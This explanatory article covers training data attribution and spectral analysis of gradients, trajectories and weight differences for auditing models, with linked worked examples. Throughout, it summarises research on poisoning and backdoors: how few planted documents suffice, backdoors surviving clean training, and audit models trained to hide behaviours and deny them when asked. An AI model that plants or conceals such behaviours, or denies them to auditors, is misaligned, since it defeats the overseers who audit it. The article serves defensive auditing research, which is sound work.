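# Tracing which training examples drive a model's dominant learning directions

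## Gradients, poisoned data and the auditor's question

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, a long list of numbers, in response to examples. Much of the change tends to run along a small number of directions, each a fixed pattern of raising some parameters and lowering others. Finding which examples drive those directions may help explain why a model behaves as it does. This is a problem in training data attribution, the family of methods that score training examples by their effect on a model. There is no single standard method for solving it, but regression diagnostics, studies of how parameters move during training, and ways of splitting gradients into components provide partial answers. Some of the links between these approaches have been derived but not tested by experiment.

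### How one example moves a model

A model's d parameters define a point θ in d-dimensional space. Training moves that point to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. Language models usually use cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to the words that come next. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss more than an equally small step in any other direction.

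The per-example gradient is this list for one training example z, written g = ∇ℓ(z; θ). *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) studies models learning to follow instructions and computes the loss only on the words of the answer, not the prompt, so g is the update that the example would contribute in that kind of training. The same example has a different gradient under a different loss or at a different moment in training.

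Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training procedure, draws a small random batch of B examples, averages their gradients and takes one step:

θ_new = θ − (η/B)(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Under this rule, each example contributes −(η/B)gᵢ to a step, and the model's total displacement over training is exactly the sum of these contributions.

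Developers of large models usually add refinements to plain SGD that make it harder to attribute each update to particular examples. Momentum carries a decaying share of earlier steps into each new one, so an example keeps affecting updates after its batch has passed. Adam, the most common optimizer, does this too, and also divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients have been, so one example's effect depends on the examples before it. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every step, a change that doesn't come from any example. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the methods which follow a training run assume plain SGD, while developers rarely train generative models that way.

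*Traceprop* (2026) points out that ordinary training calculates each example's gradient and then discards it. An auditor who needs the gradients later must make one or two more passes over the whole training set to recover them, which often takes more compute than the fine-tuning did.

### The gradient matrix

The gradient matrix G has N rows and d columns, and each row is the gradient of one training example. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) built one from 5,000 fine-tuning examples for a model with 4 billion parameters. The matrix had only 2.2 million columns because the fine-tuning trained small added matrices and left the original parameters unchanged, but it still held 11 billion numbers. If the fine-tuning had updated every parameter, the matrix would have held 20 trillion numbers. Because of this size, most work uses a compressed version.

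Singular value decomposition breaks any such table into a product of three simpler ones:

G = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in parameter space, each a unit vector perpendicular to the others. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, largest first, which measure how much gradient lies along each direction across all the examples. The entry of U for example i and direction k, multiplied by σₖ, is the component of that example's gradient along that direction.

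A toy model has two parameters and three training examples, whose gradients are (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1). The leading direction is (1, 0), with singular value 5, and the three examples load on it by 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The other direction is (0, 1), with singular value 1, and only the third example loads on it. The decomposition groups the two examples whose gradients point the same way and separates the third, without needing a description of what any example is about.

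The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of a column of V and the matching column of U leaves the product unchanged. Finding which way an example pushed the model therefore requires checking its gradient. A large singular value also does not guarantee that the model moved. Two examples with gradients (4, 0) and (−4, 0) produce a large singular value, but their gradients cancel in a batch that contains both.

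### Poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker who can slip text into the training data supplies some of the rows. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, uses "poisoning" for any attack at the training stage and dates the first known case to 2006, against a program that generated signatures of computer worms. A poisoned example is a training example that someone planted to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. A backdoor is an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or an odd string of characters.

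Some poisoning needs no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies contributions planted in public discussions to favour one entity over another. When these made up 0.1% of the training tokens (the word fragments that language models read), a model of 65 million parameters preferred the promoted entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model of the same size. Later instruction tuning removed much of this bias, especially in larger models. Anyone who thought to ask the model about the two entities could have measured the bias.

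A backdoor offers no such opening, and planting one takes few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a trigger with gibberish, which is easy to measure during pretraining. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

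Ordinary testing does little to reveal a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one during pretraining and then trained the models further on clean data. The backdoor survived, more strongly in the larger models, but the poisoned models' average score on standard benchmarks stayed within one point of the clean models'. The researchers conclude that capability tests give no hint of the backdoor.

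### With a query and without one

Sometimes an auditor can see a model's bad behaviour but doesn't know its source. According to the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that an early version of the model sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company supposedly involved in its training. The name came from an experiment that Anthropic had published. Anthropic came to believe that about 150,000 transcripts of that experiment had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. It then trained the behaviour mostly away with a small corrective dataset. Anthropic did not report a training run without the transcripts in the system card, so its diagnosis is well supported but unconfirmed.

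That case was easy because the model repeated a distinctive name, which a text search can find. Most misbehaviour includes no distinctive text to search for. In a 2026 post about its models' harmful behaviour as agents, Anthropic said it was "not initially clear what was driving the failures".

Training data attribution is meant for cases like this. The auditor turns the behaviour into a query, such as the probability the model gives the offending answer, and a method scores every training example against it. A positive score usually marks an example that reinforces the behaviour, and a negative score one that works against it. The best-known methods are TracIn, which adds up the agreement between gradients at saved points in the training run, and influence functions, which estimate the effect of deleting an example. No method is reliable for every task. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared methods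 on choosing training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts, and found no overall winner. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding the data that most influenced an output as a fundamental open problem.

Auditing is harder when nobody has complained. The auditor has a model, and perhaps its training data, but doesn't know what to look for, and so can't use a method that needs a query. Rosser notes that, in general, attribution by scoring against a query cannot reveal behaviours the user never thought to ask about, and that trying many guesses means scoring the whole dataset again for each one. Guessing is close to hopeless with a backdoor, because the auditor would have to guess the trigger.

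Methods that study a model's internal activity on known inputs face the same obstacle, because they can only find behaviours that those inputs set off. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) instead subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, layer by layer, and applied singular value decomposition to the difference. The leading directions corresponded to newly learned behaviours. By watching for unusual activity along these directions, Zhong and Raghunathan flagged between 93% and 100% of the responses that followed a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. The method required none of the fine-tuning data.

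Dominant directions are useful to an auditor who has no specific query, because the auditor can calculate them first and investigate what they do afterwards. A weight difference sums the updates from the whole training run, so one example's contribution can no longer be separated from another's. The gradient matrix keeps these contributions separate. For each of its directions, the examples with the largest entries in the matching column of U are the ones to suspect. The auditor has to assume that the bad data affected the gradients enough to produce a direction that ranks near the top, and 250 documents in a pretraining corpus may well not.

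### The retraining test and its price

An attribution score is usually a prediction about a model that nobody has trained. The way to check it is a retraining test: train again with chosen examples removed or changed, and see whether the model changes as the scores predicted. In the purest version one removes a single example i and measures

f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ)

where f is the query, θ the original model and θ₋ᵢ the model trained without example i.

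Doing this for every example takes one training run per example. That would mean 5,000 fine-tunings for Rosser's modest dataset, and one full pretraining run per document for a pretraining corpus. Souly and colleagues ran the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to then, and the 72 models they trained from scratch covered only three sizes of poison set.

Even with an unlimited budget, retraining a model without one example is an unreliable way to measure that example's effect. Two runs on identical data differ because the starting point and the order of the examples are random, and this noise easily hides the effect of one missing example. Deng and colleagues report that a model trained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several retrainings. Researchers therefore mostly remove groups of examples. To compute a common measure,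 the linear datamodeling score, they train models on random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and check whether the sums correctly rank the retrained models' outputs. Tens to hundreds of models are enough, however large the dataset, but that is still too many for most large language models. The test also assumes that the effects of single examples add up.

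Hu and colleagues trained clean models for comparison, which amounts to a retraining test with the poisoned documents removed as one large group. None of the clean models ever produced the attacker's command, with or without the trigger, so the poison as a whole was responsible. The comparison doesn't show how much any single poisoned document contributed.

### Three questions about the same examples

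The question of which examples are "behind" a direction can mean three different things, and a method that answers one version may be useless for the others.

Under plain SGD, example i's contribution to the model's movement along a direction v is the sum of −(η/B)gᵢ·v over every step at which the example appeared. The contributions of all the examples add up to the distance the model travelled along v. This calculation describes only the training run that took place, so it cannot show what would have happened without the example.

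Asking which examples would change the direction if removed means comparing the actual training run with one that leaves them out. In that other run, every later step starts from a slightly different model, so the remaining examples have different gradients. An early example can therefore matter even if it contributes almost nothing along v. An example that contributes heavily can be dispensable if the dataset holds a hundred others like it. Leverage, a measure from regression of how much power an example has to move a fit regardless of its label, is relevant to the effect of removing an example, not to the tally of what each example contributed in the actual run.

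To connect a direction in parameter space to a behaviour and the examples that caused it, an auditor has to show that moving the model along the direction brings out or suppresses the behaviour, and that training without the suspected examples prevents it. It is hard to guess which examples those will be. In their survey, Deng and colleagues describe an experiment on tracing facts in which researchers removed training examples and retrained the model. Removing the examples chosen by TRAK, a method related to influence functions, hurt the model more than removing the ones that stated the facts, although Deng and colleagues add that newer models behave more as one would expect.

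The poisoning results of Souly and colleagues show how far the answers can diverge. When a model is trained with 500 poisoned documents, all of them very probably push it towards the backdoor, and a tally of contributions would include them all. But 250 documents are enough to create the backdoor, so removing any one of the 500 should change nothing, and a method that scored each document by the effect of removing it alone would attribute the backdoor to none of them. Removing 400 together should make the backdoor fail, since 100 were too few. Nobody tested single removals, so this is an inference from the group results, but it is hard to see how they could have come out otherwise.

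## Four meanings of a dominant learning direction

All three questions take the direction v as given, but researchers choose it in at least four ways. A dominant direction may be one in which the loss curves most sharply, one along which the parameters moved furthest during a stretch of training, one along which the examples' gradients are largest or most varied, or one that accounts for much of the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version. Each definition requires decomposing a different matrix and having different records of the training run. The definitions can also give different directions in the same model, so the examples an auditor finds behind a dominant direction under one definition may not be those behind a dominant direction under another.

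### Curvature directions

The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the training loss L:

H_ij = ∂²L / ∂θ_i ∂θ_j

Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular directions in parameter space that satisfy

H u_k = λ_k u_k

The eigenvalue λ_k measures how sharply the loss bends along u_k. A step of length s along u_k changes the loss by about s(g·u_k) + ½λ_k s², where g is the gradient of the training loss. When λ_k is large, the second term outweighs the first even at small s, so a step that starts downhill soon overshoots. Under this definition, the dominant directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

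For a model with 124 million parameters, H would hold about 15 quadrillion numbers, so nobody writes it out. Without storing H, software can multiply it by any vector using about as much compute as a few gradient calculations, and the Lanczos algorithm recovers the leading eigenvectors from repeated products. The calculation needs one checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) and the training data or a large sample of it.

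Interest in these directions owes much to Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. Earlier measurements on image classifiers had found a few large Hessian eigenvalues, about as many as there were classes, and a mass of eigenvalues near zero. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much of the gradient lay in the span of the top k eigenvectors:

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

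Here g_top is the part of the gradient inside that span. In small networks trained to sort images into ten classes, f_top started low and rose close to 1 early in training. The span changed little after about the first hundred steps, although individual eigenvectors within it sometimes rotated quickly. It became less stable beyond nine dimensions, so the right number of dimensions may be one less than the number of classes. It's unclear what the number should be for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

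Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly inside this small subspace. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this on three small networks, including a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They trained normally until the gradient lined up with the top eigenvectors. When they then kept only the part of each update in the span of those eigenvectors, the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed that part and kept the small remainder, training went on as well as before. The alignment came mainly from the randomness of small batches. It vanished almost at once when they computed the gradient on the whole dataset.

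Other work supports this result but finds limits to its practical use. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reproduces it, but reports that training from the start without the top curvature directions often diverges at larger learning rates. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a quadratic loss whose large and small eigenvalues are far enough apart, there is a range of step sizes at which updates along the steep directions raise the loss and updates along the flat ones lower it.

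### Trajectory directions

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, defines dominant directions by where the parameters went. The recipe starts with the update at each step, δ_t = θ_{t+1} − θ_t. Stacking W consecutive updates as rows gives a trajectory matrix X with W rows and d columns. Because d may be a hundred million and W is usually about ten, Xu works with the small W × W table of dot products between updates, known as a Gram matrix:

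M = XXᵀ, with entries M_ij = δ_i·δ_j

The eigenvalues of M are the squared singular values σ₁², σ₂², … of X. Each eigenvector of M is a list of W weights, one per update, and the weighted sum of the updates gives the direction in parameter space:

v_k = Xᵀu_k / σ_k

Here u_k is an eigenvector of M, not of the Hessian. Suppose a model with two parameters makes the updates (2, 1) and (2, −1). Each has a dot product of 5 with itself and 3 with the other, so M has eigenvalues 8 and 2. The sum of the updates points along the leading direction, (1, 0), in which both updates move the model the same way. Their difference points along (0, 1), in which the second update reverses the first.

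Xu places the boundary between dominant and lesser directions at k*, the position where the ratio σ_k/σ_{k+1} is largest. In the example, the largest ratio is σ_1/σ_2 = √8/√2 = 2, so k* is 1.

The method needs only a series of checkpoints, not training data or gradients. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026), the checkpoints were 200 steps apart, so each row of X summed 200 optimizer steps. The main burden is storage, at about half a gigabyte per checkpoint for a model with 124 million parameters. Xu found that a random projection could shrink each update to 100 numbers and still estimate a key ratio with an average error of 7.4% and a worst error of 20%. The projected updates are enough to monitor the singular values, but recovering v_k requires the full updates because v_k is a weighted sum of them.

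Xu reports at most three dominant directions in every model studied, with two in a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple stories and three in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Xu got these counts by choosing the ratio that best tracked the loss on held-out text. The formal definition most often gives one and two instead, respectively. The gap after the third direction in GPT-2 is also small. On average, σ₃ was only 8% larger than σ₄, and it took 14 to 19 directions to account for 95% of the squared movement. So k* marks a drop in the singular values, but a good deal of movement can lie beyond it.

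The number of dominant directions seems to depend on the optimizer. Xu trained the story model with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, and with Muon, which evens out the singular values of each weight matrix's update. The two runs reached similar losses, but Xu found two dominant directions with AdamW and one with Muon. Xu calls this result preliminary, and the learning rates differed fivefold. The counts are also comparable only if both follow the same convention, because in most windows the formal definition also gives one direction for AdamW.

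Xu studied grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get unseen ones right. The experiments used small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, bracket matching and translating commands into actions. All 24 runs with weight decay grokked, and the difference σ₂² − σ₃² shrank beforehand, typically by a factor of 30 to 40. Only one of the 24 runs without weight decay grokked.

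Those totals overstate how well the gap predicts grokking. They partly reflect which runs grokked, and the runs that grokked also differed in weight decay from those that didn't. The gap also shrank in the bracket and command runs that never grokked, though more gradually. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) has a better comparison, with six runs that kept weight decay but used arithmetic operations on which the model never generalised. Only one showed a comparable decline, so weight decay alone is unlikely to explain the shrinking gap. One author did all of this work, and the largest model had 124 million parameters.

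### Per-example gradient directions

Under another definition, the dominant directions are the right singular vectors of the gradient matrix G with the largest singular values, where every row of G is computed at the same checkpoint.

An auditor can decompose G as it stands, or first centre it by subtracting the average gradient ḡ from every row. The two versions are related by

GᵀG = G_cᵀG_c + N ḡḡᵀ

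where G_c is the centred matrix and N the number of examples. The uncentred version therefore mixes the push that the examples share with the ways in which they differ, and centring leaves only the differences.

Suppose four examples have gradients (10, 1), (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, −1). Without centring, the top direction is (1, 0), with singular value 20, because every gradient has a large component along it. Centring subtracts the mean, (10, 0), from each gradient. The top direction is then (0, 1), perpendicular to the first, with singular value 2.

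The best version for an audit depends on how common the bad examples are. A few poisoned examples among thousands of ordinary ones contribute little to the average, so centring should help them stand out. If every example in a fine-tuning set teaches the same unwanted behaviour, the average includes that shared effect, and centring removes it.

An auditor can recompute the gradients from a checkpoint and the examples, but storing them is harder. In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Xu (2026) estimates that the gradient matrix for only 512 examples and a billion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes. Decomposing the N × N table of dot products between gradients takes less computation, but filling in the table still requires storing or recomputing the gradients. For large models, Xu suggests the Lanczos algorithm, which never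 needs the whole matrix at once.

### Weight-difference directions

The remaining definition needs no record of training. It is the one that Zhong and Raghunathan used, which decomposes the change in each weight matrix:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

The singular vectors here have fewer entries than those in the other definitions. A weight matrix turns a layer's inputs into outputs, so b_k is a pattern of inputs and a_k is a pattern of outputs. Only their product a_k b_kᵀ, which has the same shape as the weight matrix, is a direction in parameter space, and it covers only that matrix's parameters.

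If fine-tuning changes a 2 × 2 matrix by

ΔW = [3 3; 0 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows, then a₁ is (1, 0), b₁ is (1, 1)/√2, and σ₁ is about 4.2. In words, fine-tuning taught the layer to raise its first output when its two inputs rise together.

The auditor can rank directions only if the weight differences are kept as matrices, because flattening them all into a single vector would leave one direction, the model's total displacement. The fine-tuning method can also limit the number of directions. Training only small added matrices, as Rosser did, limits ΔW to a fixed number of nonzero singular values, often 16 or fewer, so finding only a few dominant directions in such a model is weak evidence about what it learned.

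### How far the definitions disagree

Xu compared the average gradient with the direction in which per-example gradients differed most, in a small transformer learning modular addition. At each of three checkpoints, Xu centred the gradients of 512 examples and found their top singular vector, which gives the direction of greatest difference. Its cosine with the average gradient was 0.07 at the start of training, 0.05 at step 2,000 and 0.35 after the model had grokked, corresponding to angles of about 86, 87 and 70 degrees. The examples therefore differed most in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one in which they jointly pushed the model, though less so after grokking.

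This comparison used one random seed and only the model's attention weights. Centring removes the average's contribution, which itself causes some disagreement, and the figures don't apply to the uncentred matrix. The overlap was still far above the cosine of about 0.003 that is typical for two random directions in a space of 131,072 dimensions.

Xu also found that directions from a window of optimizer updates differed from those from a window of gradients. Xu compared them by nudging the model along each direction and measuring the change in a probe of the features it had learned. On single tasks, the update directions had a peak effect 3 to 9 times that of a random direction, compared with 100 to over 300 times for the gradient directions. In a model trained on four tasks together, the update directions had no more effect than random ones, while directions from each task's separate gradients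 had 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones. Xu warns that the single-task comparison favours gradients, because the probe and the gradient are built from the same derivatives. The four-task result is harder to dismiss, because each update combined competing changes from four tasks and so obscured what the model was learning from any one of them.

Curvature and movement can disagree too. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that has only two parameters:

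L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The loss is a thousand times more curved along x than along y. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), almost entirely along x. Yet x contributes only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175, so most of the remaining improvement must come from moving along y.

In their version of SGD, each step uses one of two examples at random, and the two push x in opposite directions. With their learning rate of 0.0001 and y at 0.5, each step moves x by about 0.005 in one direction or the other and moves y steadily forward by 0.00005. The moves in x mostly cancel out, so after 1,000 steps x has typically shifted by less than 0.02, while y has moved by nearly 0.05. The direction x would rank first in a trajectory matrix built from single steps, but y would rank first in one built from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. So even under one definition, the dominant direction can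 depend on how often the developer saved the model.

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu derives a general version of this inversion. At a steady state, the movement along a direction is proportional to

|v_j·P∇L| / √h_j

where h_j is the curvature along that direction and P stands for the optimizer's rescaling of the gradient. If the rescaled gradient is equally large along two directions with curvatures 100 and 1, the model moves ten times further along the flatter one. The result also assumes that the optimizer's rescaling and the Hessian share the same eigenvectors, which is exact for plain SGD and only approximate for Adam.

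The equal-gradient assumption is doubtful because Gur-Ari and colleagues found that gradients were concentrated in high-curvature directions. Xu also assumes elsewhere that the dominant movement follows the top Hessian eigenvectors, which is hard to reconcile with this derivation. The formula shows that large movement can occur in low-curvature directions, but not how often it does.

The optimizer can make these directions differ more. Song and colleagues found that momentum and Adam-like methods enlarge the part of each update outside the top curvature directions. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) also reports that the momentum term aligns only weakly with the Hessian's eigenvectors.

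A small number of trajectory directions doesn't imply a small number of directions in each weight matrix. Xu reports that in grokked models, three to five trajectory directions recovered over 95% accuracy, but keeping the top 64 singular directions of each weight matrix reduced accuracy to chance. That test decomposed the weights themselves rather than their difference from a base model, but it still suggests that a count found under one definition may not hold under another.

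The definitions sometimes agree. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) finds that, in a 120-million-parameter language model, the leading singular vectors of a weight matrix's gradient cover that matrix's top curvature directions well. In Xu's study of functional modes, the update window, the total displacement from the starting point and the singular values of the weights all showed the change around grokking at consistent times, though agreement on timing is a weaker result than agreement on direction.

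### What an auditor needs for each

| Definition | Matrix decomposed | Records needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Hessian, d × d | One checkpoint and the training data | Repeated products of the Hessian with a vector |
| Trajectory | W updates, W × d | A series of checkpoints | Storing the checkpoints |
| Per-example gradients | Gradient matrix, N × d | One checkpoint and the examples, or stored gradients | One gradient per example, and storage |
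| Weight difference | ΔW for each weight matrix | The base and final weights | One decomposition per weight matrix |

An outside auditor often has only the final weights of a fine-tuned model and the weights of the public model it came from, which are enough to compute the weight difference. An auditor who also has the fine-tuning data can compute curvature and per-example directions at the final checkpoint. Trajectory directions are available only if the developer saved checkpoints during training.

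The definitions also differ in how easily an auditor can trace a direction to training examples. Only the gradient matrix keeps the examples separate. Each row of the trajectory matrix covers a stretch of training and may combine thousands of examples with the effects of momentum and weight decay. Those effects can dominate a direction. The Hessian averages over the dataset. An auditor who finds a direction from updates, curvature or weight differences still needs per-example gradients to connect it to the data.

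### Small gaps make directions unstable

Whichever matrix the auditor decomposes, a top direction is only meaningful if it survives small changes, such as a different sample of examples or a slightly later checkpoint. The Davis–Kahan theorem, from 1970, limits how far it can turn. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, gave a version that depends only on the eigenvalues of the original matrix. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states it in this form:

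sin Θ ≤ 2‖Â − A‖ / (λ_k − λ_{k+1})

A is the original symmetric matrix and Â is the changed one. Θ is the largest angle between the spaces spanned by their top k eigenvectors, and ‖Â − A‖ is the greatest length that a vector of length 1 can have after Â − A is applied to it. The denominator is the spectral gap, so halving the gap doubles the right-hand side. Once the right-hand side reaches 1, the theorem guarantees nothing, because no sine is larger than 1.

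Suppose a gradient matrix with two parameters has squared singular values of 10 and 4, along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The auditor now adds one example with gradient (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two directions. This changes GᵀG from

[10 0; 0 4] to [10.5 0.5; 0.5 4.5]

The change has size 1 and the gap is 6, so sin Θ can be at most 0.33, an angle of about 19 degrees. The top direction actually turns by 4.7 degrees.

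If the squared singular values had been 10 and 9.9, the same example would have turned the top direction by 42 degrees. The gap would be only 0.1, so the right-hand side would be 20, which is too large to limit the rotation. The example contributes about 5% of the total squared gradient, yet the new top direction would be nearly an equal mixture of the old top two. An auditor who ranked the training examples by their components along the top direction could get a very different list depending on whether that example was included.

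A small gap allows this instability but doesn't guarantee it. For instance, an extra example with gradient (1, 0) would have left the top direction unchanged and widened the gap. Even when the top two directions can mix, the plane they span is stable if the third singular value is much smaller. Gur-Ari and colleagues saw the same pattern, with individual eigenvectors rotating while the space they spanned remained stable. When the leading singular values are close together, it is safer to score examples against the whole group of directions, ending the group where the singular values drop clearly.

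The drop isn't always clear. In Xu's GPT-2 run, σ₃ is only 8% above σ₄, so the gap between their squares is about 17% of σ₄². If the matrix changes by half that gap or more, the theorem places no limit on the rotation.

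## What dominant directions contain and what they miss

A stable direction is useful to an auditor only if it contains the behaviour of interest and particular training examples put that behaviour there. The evidence that dominant directions contain behaviours is strongest for directions computed from weight differences, because researchers have planted behaviours in models and then found them in the leading directions. When dominant directions are defined in other ways, or the behaviour is weaker, a dominant direction can have little effect on what the model does.

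### Backdoors in the leading weight differences

Zhong and Raghunathan tested versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Each layer has two weight matrices that write into the model's running internal state, and the researchers took the top 20 singular vectors of the change in each matrix. They then ran tens of thousands of ordinary conversations through the model and recorded the range of cosines between each vector and the model's internal activity. They flagged any later input that produced a cosine outside one of these ranges.

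This design partly explains the low false-alarm rate. A new ordinary input has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest of n inputs along any one direction, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. Because this limit holds whatever the directions represent, the detection rate is the better test of whether they capture the backdoor.

In eight of nine combinations of training method and trigger type, the alarm caught at least 93% of the responses that followed a trigger. In the ninth, a model with three alternative triggers, it caught 67% of responses and only 27% of prompts before the model began to answer. The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% doesn't cover this model. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rates to two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. Retraining the model with rarer trigger words raised the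 rates to 70% of responses and 53% of prompts.

Splitting the change into directions seems to improve detection. For five models poisoned through human-feedback training, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a cruder alarm that measured only the overall size of the change in the model's activity. It caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, compared with at least 98.7% for the singular vectors. Safety training and poisoning both change the activity, and their effects can't be separated by overall size alone.

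These conditions were favourable, though, because about half of the 1,252 training examples contained a trigger in the models that Zhong and Raghunathan fine-tuned in full, and a backdoor that common should change the weights substantially. Results were weaker for an earlier set of models, which were trained on small and inconsistent data and often wrote incoherently. For those models, the alarm caught 56% of responses for one trigger type and 73% for another. In one poisoned model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it ranked only twelfth in its matrix.

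Other studies have found recognisable content in these directions. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposed weight differences in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and used a language model to judge the singular vectors, most of which it rated as related to the fine-tuning subject. After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers, for example, the top vectors matched phrases such as "alpine flowers".

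A more demanding test uses the 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which were trained to have hidden behaviours and to deny them when asked. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* kept only the top singular direction of each weight difference. This exposed far more hidden behaviours than earlier methods in models trained on synthetic documents, but did little better than the baseline in models trained on example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found the document-trained models easier to audit, so the gap may partly reflect how easy the models are to audit rather than where the behaviour lies in the weights.

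### A trace of a behaviour may not be its cause

An alarm shows that a direction responds to the trigger. A researcher has to intervene on the direction to find out whether it also causes the behaviour.

Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged components from the activity of models trained to forget certain material. That training had lowered one model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2. Removing the components raised it to 56.2, at a setting that also flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. The same method worked less well on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, which recovered the name of the series but credited the books to R. L. Stine. The flagged directions therefore contained much of what suppressed the biology answers, but not everything that had changed in the second model.

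*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that weight changes can reveal a backdoor's trigger even when the backdoor still works without them. Khilar measured how strongly the weight changes in early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. Two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model produced token rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so the largest changes mostly reflected the base model. To correct for this, Khilar compared each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes. The corrected method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. But when Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

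Control models also changed how to interpret some results in a larger model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated the top singular vectors into ranked lists of words in Qwen3.5-4B. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A related method for finding the trigger ranked the trigger just as high in these controls. That method can show that the fine-tuned model has learned to notice a phrase, but the auditor still has to check whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

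### How much data it takes to make a direction

The other half of the premise is that the behaviour in a direction comes from the data. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for this link in OLMo 7B, whose developers published its fine-tuning data. They labelled each direction with a language model's summary of the conversations that scored highest and lowest along it, then compared the labels with the topics in a sample of the data.

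A topic's share of the supervised fine-tuning examples did not predict how many directions had labels that mentioned it. Refusals made up about 1% of the examples and appeared in the labels of 16 directions, while mathematics made up nearly 8% and appeared in 15. Politics made up almost 4% and appeared in none, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three.

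Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a topic may not be enough to change the model's behaviour. OLMo's training data included plenty of mathematics, for instance, but the model solved only 8.5% of the problems on a test of school-level word problems. This fits how gradients work, since examples that a model already predicts well barely change its weights. The labels may also omit topics. They were limited to ten words, and in another model Zhong and Raghunathan found a direction whose longer description mentioned politics but whose short label did not. Nobody retrained OLMo without any of these topics, so the comparison can't show which examples created a direction.

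### Shortcuts among the small directions

Some unwanted behaviour seems to lie mostly outside the leading directions. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, studied models that learn a task partly through misleading cues. Two sentences that share many words often agree in meaning, for example, so a model may learn to count shared words instead of comparing meanings. Sun and Troitskii measured reliance on a cue by the gap

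gap = accuracy where the cue helps − accuracy where it misleads

Researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models and a Gemma model, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, on four tasks: spotting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases and checking facts. They then decomposed each difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, kept only the directions with the largest singular values, and added the result back to the base weights.

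Discarding the smaller directions narrowed the gap by 23% to 68% in all 12 combinations of model and task, and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The abstract describes the best result as fivefold, but a 68% reduction is about threefold. The best settings kept between 5% and 20% of the directions.

The improvement depended on which directions were discarded, not just on making the update smaller or lower in rank. On the toxic comments, discarding the large directions and keeping the small ones reduced accuracy faster than it narrowed the gap. Discarding directions at random gave results in between.

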